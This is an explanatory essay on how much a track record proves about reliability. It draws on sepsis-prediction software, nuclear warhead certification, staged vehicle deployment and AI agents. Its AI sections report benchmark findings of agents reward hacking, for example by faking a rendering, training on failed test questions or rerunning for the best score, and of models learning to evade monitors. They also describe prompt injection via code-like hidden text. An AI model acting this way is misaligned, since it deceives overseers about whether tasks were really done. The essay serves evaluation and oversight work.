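By 2021 the model had been in use for three years, in hundreds of hospitals. Those hospitals knew which of their patients had developed sepsis, so comparing the model's scores with outcomes would have exposed the problem early. But hospitals commonly install such tools without validating them, and many of those using this model had only Epic's figures to go on. Their adoption of it therefore did not amount to hundreds of independent judgements that it worked.

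Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different kind of model that each hospital can tune to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems while the old version ran silently in the background. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time the results were in line with the developer's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

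The new version was still wrong about most of the patients it flagged. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. It did better in hospitals where more of the cases began in the emergency department, and Wong and colleagues think it is worse at detecting sepsis that develops later, on the wards.

As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. An outsider who judged the versions by how many organisations used them would have wrongly picked the old one.

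Even the new version's results depend on the counting method. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalisations in two ways. Taking each patient's highest score gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judging every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. The second count is closer to what a nurse answering the alerts experiences. A claim about such a tool therefore means little without a definition of what counts as one alert. These hospitals used Epic's general version without local tuning, which may have lowered both results.

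### Models on sale that cheat often and seldom

Recent tests show that AI agents can behave very differently even though all of them have been released. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of "reward hacking", where an agent gets a good score by exploiting a loophole in how the task is checked instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

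All these companies had decided their models were ready for customers. The tracker doesn't show how many worse models they held back, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio for release from it. But a buyer who knows only that a model is on sale can't tell whether it cheats once in 125 runs or five times in eight.

An agent that cheats at the lowest rate, 0.8%, has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities. At 4.1%, the chance is over 98%. Gray Swan says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents have chances to cheat many times a day in ordinary work.

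The ranking of models also changes with the test. Gray Swan measured prompt injection too, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Two other Google models did best, with attackers succeeding against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The worst result, 94.3%, was for a model from Nvidia, which had helped develop some of the tracker's tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Its rate was 11%, almost three times its rate on Gray Swan's test.

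*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in several families of machine-learning tasks and ran the same seven agents on all of them. The cheating rate ranged from 20.8% to 76.1% by model and from 16.3% to 82.5% by type of task, so the task mattered at least as much as the model. A buyer with different tasks should therefore expect a different rate. Telling agents to keep their results valid lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

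### Why a good record can count for less with AI

Copies of an AI model have the same faults, as warheads of one design do, so a million people using one model are testing a single design. A company therefore gains little protection by having one copy check another's work.

Developers also replace models before a long record can build up. A coding tool that completes 10,000 checked tasks a day would complete 300,000 in a month, enough to conclude that its failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 if none failed. If a hospital tool handled 20 relevant cases in that month without failure, the assessor could conclude only that its failure rate is below about 14%. The assessor also cannot assume that the next version will be at least as good. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined five sets of tests for agents and found that cheating generally increased from one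 release to the next before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out. A company that installed every upgrade during that period would often have got a more capable agent that cheated more.

Open-ended tasks make it hard to say what conditions a record covers. A reactor shutdown device has one job, but an AI office assistant may draft contracts and analyse spreadsheets. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), the judges flagged most runs on one task for cheating and none on another, a set of competition mathematics problems. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 mostly cheated by writing training data from the test questions they had failed, while the GPT models mostly reran the same recipe with different random settings and kept the best score. A company that had used these agents only for the mathematics would have had a clean record, with no warning that they might cheat on other tasks.

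Many AI errors look like good work. An invented quotation reads like a real one, and a wrong coordinate looks as precise as a correct one. Users therefore report only some of the failures, and the bound on the failure rate has to allow for the unreported ones. The Mark 14 torpedo's faults were also hard to see, but training can make an AI agent's errors even harder to see by rewarding the agent for passing a check. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that his team had seen agents use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering, and that models can learn in training to evade monitors. The errors that remain may then be the ones that the usual checks miss.

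Attackers also adapt. The zero-failure formula is based on inputs drawn at random, but attackers choose theirs deliberately. If one hidden instruction in a million would take over an agent, a million ordinary documents might never contain it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says attackers have begun to use long passages resembling code that models mistake for real instructions. A system's record from before attackers took an interest in it is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform afterwards.

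### Why it can count for more

AI systems are also easier to judge than warheads and torpedoes in some respects, most obviously because they get more use. A popular model builds up a record within days, and because its copies are identical, a failure that one customer finds is evidence about the version that every customer uses. Driverless taxis show that such a record can support a strong claim when somebody counts the failures properly.

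Logs help even more, because they can preserve every step an agent took, while a submarine captain could only guess why a torpedo had missed. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, the judge had to name the broken rule and quote the part of the log that showed the violation, which let the researchers tell one method of cheating from another. Investigators who learn of a new kind of failure can also search old logs for it. If they have kept the inputs, they can run a new version of the system on last month's cases and compare the results. The four health systems did something similar when they kept the old sepsis model running silently beside the new one.

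For some tasks, users also find out quickly whether the system was right. A programmer can see at once whether code compiles, and a patient with sepsis usually shows clinical signs within hours or days. A hospital can therefore learn a good deal about a sepsis alert system in a few months if someone compares the alerts with what happened to the patients. There is no such quick feedback on advice about a 30-year investment or a judgement about an enemy's intentions, so even a large number of uses adds little evidence that the system is reliable.

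### A full assessment, from claim to verdict

Suppose a hospital has used a fictional AI tool called Lantern for six months. Lantern reads vital signs and nurses' notes and alerts staff to patients likely to develop sepsis. The managers want to end the nurses' routine sepsis checks on the wards and rely on Lantern alone. All the figures are invented except the proportion of patients who develop sepsis.

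The assessor begins by writing down the claim:

> On this hospital's adult wards, the current version of Lantern alerts staff in time for at least 80% of patients who develop sepsis, at 95% confidence, with the threshold set to give no more than eight false alerts for each true one.

The limit on false alerts is necessary because a tool that raised the alarm for everyone would catch every case.

Outsiders have tested nine similar tools that hospitals had already adopted, and three performed as claimed. The prior odds that Lantern performs as claimed are therefore 3 to 6, a probability of 33%. The hospital's purchase does not change these odds, because the hospital bought Lantern to meet its board's deadline for adopting AI, and the base rate already comes from adopted tools. Lantern's presence in 300 other hospitals does not change the odds either, because it came free with their records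 software.

The vendor says Lantern has monitored two million patients and that hospitals have reported only 40 missed cases. Lantern could only miss cases among the patients who developed sepsis, about 66,000 at the 3.3% rate that Wong and colleagues found in 2026. If Lantern caught 80% of those cases, it missed 13,200, and hospitals reported one miss in 330. If it caught 40%, it missed 39,600, and they reported one in 990. Nobody knows which reporting rate is right, so we can't tell from this record whether Lantern is a good tool or a bad one, and the probability stays at 33%.

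The hospital's own logs are much better evidence. Lantern recorded the time of each alert, and two doctors who could not see the alerts reviewed the patients' files to find every case of sepsis among 12,000 admissions.

| Where sepsis began | Version | Cases | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | Both | 300 | 273 (91%) |
| Wards | Old | 80 | 51 (64%) |
| Wards | Current | 20 | 16 (80%) |
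| Total | | 400 | 340 (85%) |

The old version of Lantern did not meet the claim that it misses at most 20% of cases on the wards. It missed 29 of 80 there, and if its true miss rate had been 20%, the chance of so many misses would have been less than one in a thousand. Across all cases, Lantern missed 15%, with a 95% upper bound of about 18%, but three-quarters of those cases began in the emergency department, so the overall rate is weak evidence about the wards.

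The vendor replaced the earlier version in the final weeks and says it retrained the new one on ward patients. About one in four of the vendor's earlier updates brought an improvement as large as the one needed here, which gives odds of 1 to 3 that the current version is good enough. These odds replace the general base rate because they rest on more specific evidence.

The current version caught 16 of 20 ward cases, with six false alerts for each true one. To see how much this shows, the assessor compares a good version that catches 85% of ward cases with a poor one that catches 70%:

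likelihood ratio = (0.85/0.70)¹⁶ × (0.15/0.30)⁴ ≈ 1.4

The odds rise to about 0.47 to 1, a probability of 32%. A more detailed calculation would consider every possible catch rate, but 20 cases would still provide little evidence. The confidence bound, which doesn't require a prior, also shows this, because with four misses in 20, the true miss rate could be as high as 40%.

The nurses' checks catch about 75% of ward cases. If the hospital relied on Lantern alone, it could expect to catch 0.32 × 85% + 0.68 × 70%, which is also about 75%. The change would save the nurses time, but it would probably not help patients and would have a two-in-three chance of making their care worse.

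The managers should therefore keep Lantern as an extra alarm and keep the nurses' checks. If each missed a quarter of cases independently, only about 6% would get past both. The real figure will be higher because the nurses and the software use the same vital signs, but the two together should still catch more cases than either alone. The hospital has a much stronger argument for relying on Lantern in the emergency department, where it caught 91% of cases, though the logs there still mix results from two versions of the software.

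Even if the current version does catch 85% of cases on the wards, the hospital will need about 190 cases before the upper bound on its miss rate falls to 20%. At the present rate that will take almost a year, but the vendor plans to replace the model in three months.

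## What to require before relying on an untested system

The hospital in the last example could wait for more cases, but many buyers, commanders and regulators have to decide before a useful record exists. They can ask for a few realistic tests, accept a substitute for a full test, or limit the system's use while evidence builds up.

### What a few tests can find

Suppose a fault affects a fraction *f* of units and shows up whenever someone tests an affected unit. If testers pick *n* units at random, the chance that they find the fault is:

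1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of units with the fault | 1 test | 3 tests | 10 tests | 30 tests | 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% | above 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

Three successes prove very little about high reliability. At 95% confidence, the failure probability could still be as high as 63%.

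A few tests are much better at revealing a gross fault that many copies share than one that affects few of them. If a fault would disable a fraction *f* of units, passing *n* tests multiplies the odds that the design is free of it by 1/(1 − *f*)ⁿ. Suppose an assessor starts with odds of 2 to 1 that an untested design is sound, and the suspected fault would disable half the units. Three successes multiply the odds by 8, raising the probability that the design is sound from 67% to 94%. If the fault would disable only one unit in 100, three successes leave the probability at 67%. A single explosion exposed the fault in the W52 warhead, and a few shots at a fishing net exposed the Mark 14 torpedo's depth error.

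When a fault appears only in some conditions, *f* is the share of tests in which it would appear. A thousand tests in warm weather can't find a fault that appears only in the cold. According to Miller and colleagues, American designers had few nuclear tests for each warhead, so they tested for the worst conditions they expected. That is sensible when tests are limited, but tests in the harshest conditions don't give the average failure rate in service.

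The buyer should also insist on seeing every failure. The National Research Council says testers who remove a failure from the data should document the reason so that others can review it. It also warns that operational tests are too short to reveal most problems with fatigue and ageing, so it wants the Pentagon to keep tracking equipment in the field, especially after a change of design, material or supplier.

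### Certifying warheads without exploding them

Since 1992 the United States has kept its nuclear warheads in service without exploding any. Miller (2025), in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, explains and defends the method. George Miller was the lead author of the 1987 Livermore report and later directed the laboratory. The method has five main parts:

1. Engineers inspect sample warheads for signs of ageing and other changes.
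2. They measure what each change does. They can test old explosive directly, for instance, and compare aged materials with new ones.
3. Physicists use the results in computer simulations of the explosion, which they have checked against data from past nuclear tests.
4. They compare the uncertainty in the prediction with the design's margin, meaning how far it is from the point of failure. When they refurbish a warhead, they try to increase that margin.
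5. Every year the directors of three laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command separately advise the President on the health of the stockpile and on whether it needs a nuclear test. The directors also hear from a team at another laboratory and from internal critics.

Miller argues that this is less of a break with the past than it seems. He writes that "nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests" because there were never enough tests to cover the conditions of use. Experts always had to combine the results of a few test explosions with calculations and their own judgement.

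He also thinks the calculations have improved greatly. Computers are about ten million times as powerful as they were thirty years ago. In the testing era, designers had to adjust their simulations to fit individual tests, sometimes differently within one family of designs. Today's simulations can often match tests of a broad category of warheads with little adjustment, though no single approach yet reproduces the whole set. Physicists have also solved a puzzle from the 1960s, when simulations of past tests seemed to show energy disappearing.

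The physicists John Hopkins and David Sharp argue the opposite in *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2019). Nearly all the old test data come from newly made devices, whereas the warheads in service have aged or been refurbished. Inspectors may find a change, but they need a simulation to predict how it would affect the explosion, and nobody has checked the simulations against the explosion of a warhead in its present state. Small changes can also have large effects in warheads with thin margins. Hopkins and Sharp say the standard of proof has slipped from direct evidence that a warhead works to an "absence of evidence of unacceptable performance".

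Miller replies that the laboratories regularly predict how warheads in their current state will perform. But they check these predictions by measuring materials and running scaled experiments, so Hopkins and Sharp are right that the prediction for a whole aged warhead has no track record. Confidence in the warheads therefore depends on how far they have moved from the designs that the United States exploded, though the missing track record doesn't show that they are likely to fail. Miller largely agrees, saying the method is valid as long as changes stay close to past test data and leave enough margin. He notes that the laboratories are starting to consider designs that differ in some details from tested ones.

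Some advocates of testing want a few demonstration explosions. Miller expects these would succeed and might make the laboratories overconfident, which he considers their main risk. That objection is about how people would react to a success, which would still be real evidence against a gross fault caused by ageing. His point about cost is stronger. The 1985 testing programme cost about $1.65 billion in today's money, half of what the nuclear weapons agency now spends on research, testing and engineering.

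Miller's opinion carries some weight because he has changed it. In 1992 he told Congress that further limits on testing would be imprudent. But he spent his career at a laboratory that depends on the present programme, and most of the successes he cites are secret. He recommends an extensive outside review of all the data. The last such study was in 1999.

Even on Hopkins and Sharp's view, the evidence that American warheads are reliable goes far beyond their deployment. The United States exploded every type now in its stockpile at least once during development, and it has kept the data. A country that has never exploded its own design, and has no data from anyone else, has nothing to check its simulations against, so the American example is no reason to trust its weapons.

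### The W80

The W80, a cruise-missile warhead, shows that even a good substitute for a full test can miss a serious fault. Los Alamos had tested the warhead extensively without nuclear explosions, including at the lowest temperature it could face in service, and found no problems. Earlier nuclear tests had also succeeded. Just as the warhead was ready for deployment, the laboratory exploded one at that low temperature. The first stage produced only a small fraction of its expected yield, too little to drive the second stage.

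Miller and colleagues call the result a complete surprise. Without the cold test, the designers would have judged the W80 fit for service. Los Alamos changed the design, and the new version worked in the cold. The laboratories then ran similar tests on several other warheads and found a milder form of the problem in the B61 bomb.

Like the Mark 14's depth recorder, the non-nuclear tests gave a good result whether or not the fault was there, so repeating them would have provided no further evidence.

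An assessor can judge a substitute by how many known faults it would have caught. Suppose a simulation always passes sound designs and would have flagged eight of ten past failures. A clean result is then five times as likely for a sound design as for a faulty one. If the simulation would have flagged only two, a clean result is just 1.25 times as likely. Miller says today's simulations explain many of the old surprises, which is encouraging, but explaining a failure afterwards is easier than predicting it. A fairer check would withhold some of the old results from the people who build the simulations and see whether the simulations predict them.

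### What red-team tests of AI can prove

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. To test an AI model, it often sends a fixed set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the zero-failure formula to such tests. One of the best-known sets, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174.

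| Rate of harmful answers | Clean prompts needed to rule it out at 95% confidence | Chance that a model with this rate passes all 520 | Clean prompts for a likelihood ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59% | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 95% | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% | 921,028 |

The last column compares a model with the stated rate to one with half that rate. A regulator might need a ratio of 100 if it started with even odds and thought that releasing the worse model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

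Kaur examined eight widely used sets of prompts, the largest with 2,100. Seven are big enough to rule out a rate of one in 100, but none can rule out one in 1,000. A laboratory can therefore use them to support a claim about common kinds of harm, but it needs other evidence for a rare and catastrophic kind.

These figures assume that every prompt is an independent trial, but many prompts are paraphrases of each other. If a set is made up of groups of 25 similar prompts, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts give only as much information as about 153 independent ones. The prompts may also differ from those the model will receive. Kaur compared two of the sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The test prompts may be closer to what real attackers send, but Kaur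 knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

A skilled attacker who adapts each prompt to the previous answer can provide stronger evidence than a fixed set of prompts. Suppose such an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio in favour of the model being safe is 9. With fixed prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to reach the same ratio if an unsafe model gave one harmful answer in 1,000 and a safe model one in 2,000. But if the adaptive attack also succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would give a ratio of only 1.5.

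Those success rates are invented. To measure the first, a laboratory has to try the attack on a model it already knows is dangerous, and Kaur says almost no laboratories report doing this. A buyer should ask for that rate. The buyer should also count a whole attack of 100 prompts as one trial, because each prompt depends on the answers before it.

### Access for outside evaluators

Someone who can only send prompts to a finished model cannot see how its developer trained it or how it behaved inside the company. Two leading developers gave outsiders more access in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models.

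According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has narrower access and needs the company's approval to publish.

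A month later, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

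In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the four choices but objected that their access was less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The post also quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

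As with the Pentagon's test office, a lack of bad news is weaker evidence when some bad news would stay hidden. Suppose an evaluator never raises a false alarm, would find 60% of serious problems and can publish freely. The absence of an unfavourable report is then 2.5 times as likely for a model without a serious problem as for a model with one. If the developer would block half of the unfavourable reports, that ratio falls to about 1.4. Giving the evaluator the right to describe what the developer withheld recovers some of that loss.

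Reuters also reports experts' concern that developers choose their own evaluators. These assessments concern the developer's safety work. They may show that a model is unlikely to deceive its makers, but they do not measure how often it makes errors in a customer's accounts.

### Staged use

Even a strong case made before deployment has some chance of being mistaken, and Strigini (2025) shows how much that chance matters. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system fails once in 10 million missions, but thinks it could fail once in 100 if that estimate is wrong. The overall failure probability is then about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the 10% doubt. If separate evidence guaranteed a rate of at most one in 10,000 even when the main argument was wrong, the overall probability would fall to about one in 100,000.

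A common response to such doubt is to limit use of the system at first. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use a form of conservative Bayesian inference to work out how quickly an owner can expand that use. In the simplest version, the assessor states the probability that the system has no dangerous faults, assumes the worst about any fault that does exist, and calculates how much further use would keep the chance of a mishap within a chosen limit.

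Suppose the assessor is 80% sure that a driverless vehicle has no dangerous faults and accepts a 10% chance of a mishap. One vehicle has driven for a month without one. The calculation allows three more vehicle-months:

1. The worst fault to have is one with about a 61% chance of staying hidden for that first month. A more serious fault would probably have shown itself already, and a milder one would be less likely to cause a mishap soon.
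2. After the clean month, the probability that this fault exists has fallen from 20% to 0.2 × 0.61 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.61), or about 13%.
3. If it exists, the chance that it causes a mishap in the next three vehicle-months is 1 − 0.61³, or about 77%.
4. The overall chance of a mishap is therefore 0.13 × 0.77, or about 10%.

The allowance is always three times the clean record, so the fleet can grow quickly. Bishop and colleagues give this example:

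| Month | Vehicles | Clean vehicle-months by the end | Further vehicle-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet then stays at nine vehicles, 39 vehicle-months will last a little over four months.

How quickly use can expand depends heavily on the assessor's starting confidence. If the owner wants a 95% chance of no mishap, an assessor who starts 92% sure can allow five times as much further use as the system has already had. One who starts 82% sure can allow only the same amount again, and one who starts 50% sure can allow a fifth of it. Bishop and colleagues warn against starting too high, because even expensive and carefully checked systems have had glaring faults. The early Space Shuttle software, for example, had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

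A growing fleet also uses up its allowance faster. With an allowance of five times past use, a clean year covers the next five years if the fleet stays the same size. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time. Total use then reaches six times the first year's after √6, or about 2.4, years, so the clean year covers only about 17 more months.

Early users still carry the risk in a staged release. In the example, the chance of a fault was still 20% when the first vehicle set out. Staging can limit how many people a fault harms, but it cannot make a faulty vehicle safe. Suppose the fault causes one mishap in ten vehicle-months on average. Releasing 1,000 vehicles at once would lead to about 100 mishaps in the first month. The staged plan has a 73% chance of revealing the fault within 13 vehicle-months. The owner could then stop the release to protect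 later customers, although someone may already have been hurt.

The owner should tell early users about the risk, get their agreement, and compensate them if something goes wrong. Pedestrians near a test vehicle have no chance to agree, which is a reason to begin on a closed track. If a tool only makes predictions, staff can first compare them with what happens, without acting on them.

Staging also fails if the product or its use changes between stages. For instance, one vehicle can't cover all the places where a fleet will go. A single mishap destroys the confidence built up by the record. Complex machine-learning systems probably have faults, so for ordinary road vehicles Bishop and colleagues recommend staging only for early use. Staging doesn't help with a warhead, which has no small-scale use to learn from.

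### What to demand, and what to do without it

How much evidence to demand depends on what a failure would cost. Compare relying on the system with the best alternative. If reliance gains *G* when the system works and loses *L* when it fails, it is worthwhile only when the failure probability is below:

*G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the loss from a failure equals the gain from a success, the system only has to work more than half the time, and a few tests may be enough. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the failure probability must be below 1%, which takes 299 realistic trials with no failures to show at 95% confidence. If the loss is 9,999 times the gain, the failure probability must be below 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 such trials.

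| Stakes and kind of failure | Example | Evidence to demand | If you can't get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, reversible | AI drafts internal reports | A few trials on your own work, then checks on a random sample | Use it for a trial period and stop if errors are common |
| Low, irreversible | AI deletes old files | Trials on copies, including awkward cases; about 300 clean ones for a 1% limit | Keep a backup or add a delay, so that people can undo mistakes |
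| High, reversible | AI changes a bank's payment software | A realistic test with the usual staff, staged use with checked results, and a rehearsed way to restore the old version | Narrow its use, and keep the old system running beside it |
| High, irreversible | An interceptor must stop a nuclear warhead | Independent operational tests in the worst expected conditions, enough trials for the tolerable failure rate, and a new assessment after major changes | Use a different system as a backup, or refuse to rely on it |

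For the two high-stakes rows, the buyer should ask for a safety case, a written argument that links each claim to its evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the supplier of an AI model may update it outside the buyer's control. The contract should therefore let the buyer keep the version it assessed, or at least require notice before a change. Otherwise, the safety case may describe a product the buyer no longer has.

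A fallback needs its own test. Staff who last worked without the AI two years ago may no longer be able to take over, so the owner should have them practise. A backup AI may also be less independent than it looks, since products from different sellers may run on the same underlying model. Limiting the system to a narrower task helps if the assessor has evidence for that task, as the hospital did for its emergency department.

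An owner can sometimes keep an untested system available without relying on it. A commander under attack should fire an untested interceptor if it might work and nothing better is available. But the government should not take risks beforehand that make sense only if the interceptor works, such as provoking a nuclear-armed opponent. When a system can do irreversible harm, as a targeting tool can, there may be no safe way to use it even as a last resort, and the owner should keep it out of service until the required evidence exists.
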